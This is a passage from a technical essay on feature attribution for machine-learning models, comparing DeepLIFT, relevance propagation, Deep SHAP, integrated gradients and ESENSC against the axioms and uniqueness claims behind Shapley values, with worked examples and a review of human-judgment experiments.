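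This also means that the basic rule satisfies implementation invariance in ReLU networks, since a gradient depends only on the function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) cites Sundararajan and colleagues for the claim that relevance propagation lacks this property. Sundararajan and colleagues report the same numbers for relevance propagation as for DeepLIFT. Leaving the bias out of $z_j$, as Bach and colleagues do in an introductory example, produces these numbers. This version restores the correct total of 1, but its attributions depend on how the network implements the function, so the claim is true of this version but not of the basic rule.

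The basic rule is still inconsistent, because a gradient depends only on how the function behaves near the input. For example, at $x = 2$ with 0 as the filler, the feature raises the output from 0 to 1 in both $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ and $x/2$. The basic rule gives the feature 0 in the first model, which is flat there, and 1 in the second.

Gradients can also jump. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 10)$. When $x$ passes 10, the gradient times the input jumps from 0 to just over 10, and the bias gets a contribution of −10 to compensate, although the output has barely changed. DeepLIFT with a zero reference gives $x$ a contribution equal to that small change in the output.

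A sigmoid outputs ½ when its total input $z$ is 0, so $a(z)/z$ becomes very large in magnitude when $z$ is close to 0. Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule did not give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid functions.

### The larger of two numbers

Networks often take the maximum of several values, and Shrikumar and colleagues list this operation among their open problems. A ReLU network can compute the larger of $a$ and $b$ as $b + \text{ReLU}(a - b)$. With $a = 5$, $b = 4$ and a reference of 0 for both, the ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 1, so Rescale uses a multiplier of 1. Rescale therefore assigns 5 to $a$ and −4 to $b$ through the ReLU, and another 4 to $b$ through the separate $b$ term. The totals are 5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$.

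The Shapley values for $a$ and $b$ are 3 and 2, since $a$ adds 5 if it comes first and 1 if it comes second. RevealCancel gives the same values here. It assigns $\tfrac12 \cdot 5 + \tfrac12 \cdot 1 = 3$ to the ReLU's positive input and $\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot (-4) = -2$ to its negative input, so $b$ gets $4 - 2 = 2$.

Giving everything to the larger number is defensible. Integrated gradients also do this, because $a$ stays larger than $b$ along the whole path from the reference to the input. For the similar case of a minimum, Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". In Lundberg and Lee's profit-sharing survey, the most common answer matched the Shapley values.

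Consistency gives a less subjective test. Here are two models at the input $(1, 1)$, with 0 as the reference:

| Model | $x_1$ alone | $x_2$ alone | Both | Rescale | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(5x_1, 4x_2)$ | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5, 0 | 3, 2 |
| $5x_1 + 5x_2 - \min(4x_1, 8x_2)$ | 5 | 5 | 6 | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

In both models, $x_1$ contributes 5 on its own and 1 when added to $x_2$. Rescale nevertheless attributes 5 to $x_1$ in one model and 1 in the other. ReLU networks without biases can compute both models, so the basic rule of relevance propagation gives the same numbers as Rescale. Both methods are locally accurate here but violate consistency.

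Lundberg and Lee deduced DeepLIFT's inconsistency from a theorem that lacked a premise. These two models confirm their conclusion about the Rescale rule without using the theorem. The rule also violates symmetry on the second model, where the two features are interchangeable in the game but get attributions of 1 and 5.

RevealCancel matches the Shapley value in both rows, but it too can explain the same function in two ways. Consider the largest of three numbers, 5, 4 and 3. A network can compare the first two and then bring in the third, or compare the last two and then bring in the first:

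| Method | 5 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RevealCancel, first two compared first | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| RevealCancel, last two compared first | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Shapley value | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

In the first row, the smallest number gets more credit than the middle one. RevealCancel solves each neuron's two-player game exactly, but the combined result depends on which games the network contains.

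### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass and replaces its rules with Shapley values for small parts of the network. Suppose the inputs $y_i$ feed components $f_j$, whose outputs $x_j$ feed a last component $f_3$. Deep SHAP computes each component's Shapley values, divides them by the differences from the average to get multipliers, and chains these:

$$\phi_i(f_3, y) \approx \left[ \sum_j \frac{\phi_i(f_j, y)}{y_i - E[y_i]} \cdot \frac{\phi_j(f_3, x)}{x_j - E[x_j]} \right] (y_i - E[y_i])$$

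On the left, $f_3$ stands for the whole network's output as a function of $y$. The formula is fast because Shapley values are easy to compute exactly for a linear component, a maximum, or a component with one input.

The sign is "≈" because a multiplier records one average slope for each connection, whereas the Shapley value depends on how a component responds to different combinations of inputs. In the second network above, if the components are the weighted sums and ReLUs, Deep SHAP explains each component exactly, but chaining the multipliers gives 2 and −1 instead of the Shapley values 1.5 and −0.5. The result also depends on how the network is divided into components. Deep SHAP attributes the maximum of 5 and 4 correctly if it treats the maximum as one component, but it gives 5 and 0 if the network builds the maximum from a ReLU and two sums.

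Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, interpreted the Rescale rule the same way. The rule finds the exact Shapley value for the nonlinear function and then passes it back linearly. They call this "clearly an approximation", but it satisfies local accuracy and takes about as long to compute as a backward pass.

They also corrected the reference by comparing the input with individual reference inputs and averaging the results. The original Deep SHAP compared it with the average input, but the output for an average input is generally not the average output. Suppose $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often and the model computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$. For $x = 2$ the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the feature should get the difference, 0.5. The average input is 1, where the output is 0, so comparing with it gives the feature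 1. Comparing with 0 and 2 separately gives 1 and 0, which average to the correct 0.5.

Chen and colleagues proved in general that if absent features take their values from a background dataset regardless of the present features' values, the SHAP values are the average of the Shapley values computed with each background example as the single reference. The proof applies to exact Shapley values, so averaging does not remove the error the chain rule introduces for each reference.

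If DeepLIFT's only reference is a black image, black pixels get no credit, even where the darkness matters, because they do not differ from the reference. Chen and colleagues found that DeepLIFT gave dark regions low attributions on a network for classifying small photographs, and that using 1,000 random training images as references corrected this.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, extended the method to chains of different models, such as a neural network that feeds a set of decision trees. They proved by induction that the attributions at every stage add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the reference. The proof requires only that each component's attributions add up, because rescaling them to pass on the credit from the next stage preserves the total. It establishes local accuracy but does not address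 consistency. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee implementation invariance, and for high-stakes decisions they suggest running axiomatic methods to completion or using interpretable models.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT and Deep SHAP as biased estimators. Using more background examples reduces sampling noise but not this bias. Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation, an alternative, passes probability distributions through the network. It had lower bias than DeepLIFT in one empirical study, but Chen and colleagues note that it needs many more model evaluations.

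### Why people still pass credit backwards

The usual defence of these methods is that they need little computation. Exact Shapley values for an image of 100 by 100 pixels involve $2^{10{,}000}$ sets of pixels, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that even one sampled order takes 10,000 runs of the network. DeepLIFT needs one run for the input, one for the reference and one backward pass. With 100 references, it still takes far less computation than 100 sampled orders. For a network that feeds decision trees, Chen and colleagues found in 2021 that Deep SHAP was ten times faster than Kernel SHAP, the next fastest method they tried. Deep SHAP also did better in a test that removed the most important pixels.

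Speed is a good reason to accept an approximation if its error is small, but the examples above show that the error can be large. The removal tests are reassuring about the networks tested, but they measure whether a method finds influential features, not whether it divides the credit as the Shapley value would.

Passing credit backwards also makes it possible to explain a prediction when different companies own the models behind it. Chen and colleagues describe a bank whose lending model uses a fraud score and a credit score from other companies. Model-agnostic methods would need access to all three models. With Deep SHAP, the bank can send each company the credit assigned to its score, and the company can pass that credit back through its own model to the original data without revealing the model. The companies only have to agree on a common set of references.

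A more fundamental reply is that these methods are meant to describe the computation inside the network. Two networks can reach the same output by different steps, and someone studying those steps wants attributions that reflect the difference. On this view, implementation invariance is the wrong requirement. The reply is strong for attributions to hidden neurons, which have no counterpart in the function itself. It is weaker for attributions to input features, because people usually read those as describing the model's behaviour, and the share of $x_1$ in the same behaviour cannot be both 1.5 and 2.

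A method meant to follow a network's computation must depend on all of it. Chen and colleagues cite a finding by Sixt and others that the results of many modified backward methods do not depend on the parameters of the later layers, with DeepLIFT as the exception.

Current work on relevance propagation mostly concerns transformers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that they require new rules for normalization and multiplication. Transformers multiply attention weights by other activations, and the older rules do not specify how to divide a product's relevance between its factors. Ancona and colleagues had already noticed that attributions from their gradient form of DeepLIFT do not add up to the correct total for functions such as $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_2)$. At $(3, 1)$ the output is 2, but each feature gets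 2, for a total of 4.

If a rule splits the credit for each product equally between its two factors, the attributions sum to the correct total. For a product of two inputs with zero references, they also match the Shapley values. For a product of three inputs, they again depend on the order of the operations. If all three inputs are 1, computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives ¼, ¼ and ½, while computing $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives ½, ¼ and ¼. The Shapley values are ⅓ for each input.

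Such details could matter more as the software becomes more automatic. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents DynamicLRP, which applies relevance propagation to the graph of basic operations that a program records to compute gradients. It works for any model with such a graph, so new architectures don't need their own rules.

Researchers now choose among the rules mainly by how well they perform. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a 2024 set of rules for transformers, to score each token's relevance while a model generates its answer. It presents the conservation of relevance as an advantage over gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses the same rules to study why language models fail on realistic benchmarks, by attributing the difference between two tokens' scores. It states that AttnLRP relaxes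 strict conservation, but adopts it because it gives more faithful attributions than other methods. Neither choice rests on the uniqueness theorem, and the second gives up exact local accuracy.

Other researchers use relevance propagation to find which components of a language model are responsible for a behaviour. Measuring every component's effect directly would take too many runs, so *RelP* (2025) estimates the effects with the coefficients from relevance propagation. The players are then the components, and a researcher can check the most important estimates by intervening on them.

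For input features, the corresponding check is to remove one feature and run the model again. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares relevance propagation scores with the results of this check. Even perfect agreement would not make the scores Shapley values, because removing a feature from the full input measures only one of its marginal contributions, the one it makes when added last.

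## From the theorem to a recommendation of Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee write that Theorem 1 gives every additive feature attribution method a "strong incentive" to use SHAP values. Their argument for this recommendation has three premises:

1. LIME, DeepLIFT and the other methods on their list are additive feature attribution methods.
2. Such a method should have local accuracy, missingness and consistency.
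3. Only Shapley values have all these properties.

They conclude that the methods should use Shapley values, and SHAP values in particular.

Any method that returns one number per feature belongs to the class of additive feature attribution methods, so membership is easy to grant. The uniqueness claim becomes true once we fix the constant term and add symmetry as an assumption. But the repaired theorem still gives a separate set of attributions for each value function, so it provides no reason to prefer SHAP over Shapley values computed from a different one. It also doesn't show that a method should have the properties it assumes when they conflict with other reasonable properties.

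### The choice of value function

The main alternatives to the conditional expectation that defines SHAP are a single baseline, a new model trained for each set of features, and a marginal expectation, which draws the unknown features without regard to the known ones. Sundararajan and Najmi use the name Baseline Shapley for the Shapley values computed with a single baseline. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) that Kernel SHAP is meant to estimate the conditional expectation but estimates the marginal one.

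The difference can change the sign of an attribution. Suppose a hospital's risk score adds 8 points for smoking and subtracts 2 for drinking coffee. Half of the patients smoke. Three quarters of smokers and one quarter of non-smokers drink coffee. A patient who smokes and drinks coffee scores 6.

| Treatment of unknown habits | Neither known | Only smoking known | Only coffee known | Both known | Attribution of smoking | Attribution of coffee |
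|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional expectation | 3 | 6.5 | 4 | 6 | 2.75 | 0.25 |
| Marginal expectation | 3 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 4 | −1 |
| Single baseline, neither habit | 0 | 8 | −2 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

In the first row, learning only that the patient drinks coffee raises the expected score from 3 to 4, even though the model subtracts points for coffee. This happens because coffee drinkers are more likely to smoke. Each row defines a different cooperative game, and the repaired theorem allows only that game's Shapley values as attributions.

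Retraining would reproduce the first row if the score were the best possible prediction from both habits and each smaller model gave the best possible prediction from one habit. With limited data or a poorly fitted model, retraining would give different numbers.

The theorem gives no reason to report 0.25 for coffee instead of −1 or −2. But it does settle how to divide the credit once somebody has chosen a game, so Sundararajan and Najmi go too far when they conclude that the variety of Shapley values makes the uniqueness result "meaningless".

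Even the conditional expectation can be estimated in different ways. The obvious way is to average the model's output over the patients who share the known values. With precise measurements, however, a single value may identify the patient. Every non-empty set of features then has the same worth, so all features get equal attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on ten features of 442 diabetes patients. The model relied heavily on body mass index and ignored sex, but they report that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data would give the two features identical attributions. Treating nearby values as equal avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

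Computing the marginal expectation can instead require running the model on impossible inputs, for example when one column is the product of two others. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22. They cite Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs Kernel SHAP uses, so the explanations look fair.

The analyst also has to decide which columns count as features. Suppose the hospital's data contain a second coffee column, identical to the first. If both columns are players, conditioning gives 0.25 to each of them, and smoking's attribution falls from 2.75 to 2.5, even though the scores of real patients haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same function could disagree for this reason if one included a duplicate of a sensitive feature.

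Using Shapley values also requires choosing which output to explain. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) examines whether explanations agree for the log-odds, the probability and the final decision of one model. They can differ. Suppose the log-odds start at −3.5, two features add 3 and 1, and a bank approves the loan if the final log-odds are above zero. The features' Shapley values are 3 and 1 for the log-odds but ½ each for the decision, because the bank approves only when both features are present.

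### A definition that does not fit the properties

Lundberg and Lee state their properties for values of the form $f(h_x(z'))$, the output on one filled-in input, but a conditional expectation is an average over many inputs. In the hospital example, the expectation is 4 when only coffee is known, a score no patient can have. Lundberg and Lee handle this by letting $h_x(z')$ be an input with gaps, $z_S$, and replacing $f(z_S)$ with $E[f(z) \mid z_S]$. If we instead define $f_x$ directly as that average, Young's theorem applies as long as suitable models can produce every game.

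A suitable model can give the sets of features any worths we choose, provided that for each set some possible patients match the explained patient on exactly those features. The model's output for the explained patient determines the worth of the full set. We can then choose outputs for patients who differ in one feature to get any desired worth for the sets that lack one feature, and continue down to the empty set. Each choice affects only the worths of the set in question and smaller ones. This argument fails if some combinations of feature values never occur, as when one feature is an exact copy of another, and such data would need a separate proof.

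### Uniqueness theorems for other methods

Suppose everyone agrees on the baseline. One could still prefer other axioms, and some of these single out other methods.

The model $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ outputs 216 at the input $(5, 1)$. Sundararajan and Najmi report that, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give 180 to the first feature and 36 to the second, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46. The model depends only on the sum of the features, so one might want a unit of either to receive the same credit. Integrated gradients give both features 36 per unit, while Baseline Shapley gives the first 34 and the second 46.

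Sundararajan and Najmi turn this preference into an axiom called proportionality. Their lists of axioms for the two methods share linearity, symmetry, zero credit for ignored features and independence from units of measurement. The only difference is that the list for integrated gradients adds proportionality, while the list for Baseline Shapley adds demand monotonicity, the condition on raising a feature's value.

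*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports criticism of that proof for integrated gradients, and of the original 2017 uniqueness claim, to which other researchers found counterexamples. It proves several corrected versions. One uses completeness, linearity, zero credit for ignored features and symmetric monotonicity. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one model never rises faster with feature $i$ than another model does with feature $j$, anywhere between the baseline and the input, then $i$ must not get more credit per unit of change than $j$. It also requires that a feature equal to its baseline value get zero credit.

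Symmetric monotonicity resembles consistency, but it depends on the model's behavior between the baseline and the input. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2, 2)$, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients divide the credit 100 to 1. The Shapley value divides it equally, because the model outputs zero if either feature is absent, which makes the features interchangeable in the game. Integrated gradients therefore violate the game-theoretic form of symmetry. They also violate consistency, as the comparison of $x_1x_2$ with $x_1^2x_2$ showed.

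The paper calls the equal division naive. Kumar and colleagues make a similar complaint about how Shapley values treat products of independent features that each average zero. If two such features have the values 100 and 0.01, each gets half the credit for the output of 1. The equal split can be defended because neither feature moves the output from zero without the other. Whether it is the better answer depends on whether the user cares about the features' presence or their amounts.

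A second rival comes from the cost of computation. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, propose a rule that looks at each feature only when it is added first and when it is added last. With $v(\varnothing) = 0$, the average of these two contributions is

$$b_j = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{j\}) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})\bigr].$$

The rule gives every feature its $b_j$, then divides the remainder of $v(N)$ equally among the features for which at least one of the two contributions is nonzero. For $n$ features, this takes $2n + 2$ values of the game instead of $2^n$. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes related equal-surplus rules as common baselines because they require so little computation.

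With $n \geq 4$ features, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies the following five axioms. The first two are efficiency and the null-player axiom. The third requires the rule to agree with the Shapley value whenever no interaction involves more than two features. The fourth requires the difference between two features' attributions to stay the same if the differences between their contributions stay the same and the set of features that share the remainder does not change. The fifth, information parsimony, allows the rule to depend on at most $2n + 2$ values of the game. The Shapley value satisfies all of these except information parsimony.

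ESENSC violates consistency. In an example from Hiraki and colleagues, a model outputs 1 when features 2, 3 and 4 are all present. Otherwise it outputs 0.1 if feature 1 is present and 0 if not. Feature 1 never lowers the output. $b_1$ is 0.05 and the other three $b_i$ are 0.45 each, which sum to 1.4. The attributions must sum to 1, so ESENSC subtracts 0.1 from each, leaving feature 1 with −0.05. If feature 1 had no effect at all, it would get 0, so its attribution falls when its contributions rise.

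| Property, judged by the game | Shapley value | Integrated gradients | ESENSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accuracy | yes | yes | yes |
| Missingness | yes | yes | yes |
| Consistency | yes | no | no |
| Symmetry | yes | no | yes |

Information parsimony limits computation and does not define what makes an explanation correct. Hiraki and colleagues judge their rule by how closely it matches exact SHAP values. On a dataset of house prices, it matched them closely, and generally more closely than Kernel SHAP did. Integrated gradients pose a more serious challenge to the premise that methods should have Lundberg and Lee's properties, because the axioms behind integrated gradients rest on a different view of what the user wants to know. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations* concludes that a single best attribution method is unlikely.

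### Lundberg and Lee's experiments

Lundberg and Lee also tried to support the properties with evidence. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with the explanation given by a person who understands the model, and recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to explain a sickness score and 52 people to divide a \$5 profit among three men. They compared the most common answer in each group with SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT and found much stronger agreement with SHAP.

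These results count against the versions of LIME and DeepLIFT that Lundberg and Lee tested, but they are weak evidence for the axioms. Each group saw only one model, so the surveys could not test consistency. The sickness score tests symmetry, but every efficient and symmetric rule, including equal division, gives 1 and 1. The profit story excludes equal division but not ESENSC, which matches the Shapley values of \$3, \$2 and \$0 because the only interaction is between the first two men. So a rule that violates consistency matches both answers. Lundberg and Lee also report only the most common answer, so readers can't tell how many people disagreed with it.

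Lundberg and Lee ran a test without human judges on a network that classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They took 20 images, used each method to select 20% of the pixels for removal, with the aim of turning an 8 into a 3, and measured the change in the log-odds between the two digits. The comparison included LIME, Kernel SHAP and two versions of DeepLIFT, the newer of which better approximates Shapley values. They reported that methods closer to the Shapley values performed better.

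Like other removal tests, this one measures only whether a method picks influential pixels, and testing a single network can't reveal a violation of consistency. The comparison was also uneven, because LIME and SHAP explained the network's output while both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalized version of an earlier layer. The results are a reason to use Shapley values to find influential pixels, though the sample of 20 images is small.

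In their 2019 paper on trees, Lundberg and colleagues compared explanation methods with human consensus in 12 scenarios based on simple models. Methods based on Shapley values agreed with the consensus in all 12, and the Saabas method did not. A lucky match is less likely with 12 scenarios than with two. But testing consistency itself would require asking people to divide the credit under two related models and checking whether a feature's share fell when its contributions had not.

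### Whether people accept the axioms

d’Eon and Larson (2020), in *Testing Axioms Against Human Reward Divisions in Cooperative Games*, put several of the axioms to a direct test. Their participants read about three characters who play a video game online. They saw how much gold each character or group could earn, and divided the 60 pieces that all three earned together. After excluding careless answers, d'Eon and Larson had 75 participants in an experiment with 11 games and 74 in another with 17. The interface accepted only divisions that added up to 60, so people could not reject efficiency.

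| Axiom | Result |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | 86.7% of divisions gave interchangeable players equal amounts |
| Null player | 11% of divisions gave nothing to a player who added nothing |
| Additivity | 58.1% of comparisons satisfied it, mostly because some people always divided equally |

People also gave more weight to what the players could earn alone than the Shapley value does. In one game, two players could each earn 40 alone, the third could earn 10, and any pair could earn 60. In another, nobody could earn anything alone, the first two could earn 45 together, and the other pairs could earn 15. The Shapley value is 25, 25 and 10 in both games, but participants divided the gold more equally in the second.

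d'Eon and Larson infer that people do not obey strong monotonicity, the game-theoretic version of consistency, because otherwise they would have satisfied additivity and given null players nothing. As with Theorem 1, this inference needs symmetry. Most participants did respect symmetry, so the inference is reasonable for the group, though it does not identify which individuals broke strong monotonicity.

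de Clippel and Rozen (2022), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, found that a mixture of equal division and the Shapley value described how impartial observers divided money. In their games, players earned nothing alone. d'Eon and Larson found that such mixtures fitted poorly once players could earn something by themselves.

A defender of SHAP can reply that these people were sharing rewards, not explaining predictions. A player who adds nothing may still deserve some of the gold, and one participant remarked that groups in such games usually split it evenly. Such concerns about fairness don't apply to a model's input features. This is a good reply, but it applies equally to Lundberg and Lee's story about three men dividing \$5. If that story supports Shapley values, the later experiments count against them. It seems better to give both the story and the experiments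 little weight.

Agreement with intuition also doesn't show that an explanation is useful. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and others in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. They also cite an experiment in which Weerts and others found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

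### Shapley values as a default

Shapley values can be a sensible default even if other attributions are also acceptable. A shared rule makes it harder for analysts to choose whichever division suits them, and two analysts who agree on the value function will get the same answer if they compute it exactly. Consistency guarantees that if retraining a model raises all of a feature's contributions, the feature's attribution will not fall. Even *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), which proposes dropping symmetry to use causal knowledge, describes Shapley's axioms and the resulting uniqueness as "coveted properties".

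Lundberg and colleagues call exact Shapley values "optimal", meaning that no other method in the class has the desired properties. Their better evidence is a benchmark comparing eight explanation methods on 21 metrics, across three types of model and three datasets. Their tree algorithm performed best overall. It also computes the values quickly, so computation time is no longer much of a reason to prefer another rule for tree models.

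In many cases the choice of rule makes little difference. Kumar and colleagues, who oppose Shapley values as a general solution, accept that these values match common intuition for linear models with independent features. Hiraki and colleagues prove that ESENSC and the Shapley value coincide whenever interactions involve at most two features. In the hospital example, once the analyst chooses the marginal expectation, smoking contributes 4 and coffee −1 in either order. Any weighting of the orders therefore gives the same result, and the disagreement about coffee came entirely from the value function.

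*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces Shapley values as the only method with efficiency, symmetry, additivity and zero credit for uninformative features. It separately distinguishes the marginal version from the conditional one, because it also uses a property that only the marginal version has.

Even if Shapley values are the default, users should choose another method when they have a different question. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature can outrank others by Shapley value even if it appears in none of the minimal rules that guarantee a prediction, so someone looking for such a rule should compute it directly. A patient who wants to lower the hospital's score needs to know the effect of each change. Giving up smoking would lower the score by 8 and giving up coffee would raise it by 2, whether coffee's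 attribution is 0.25 or −1.
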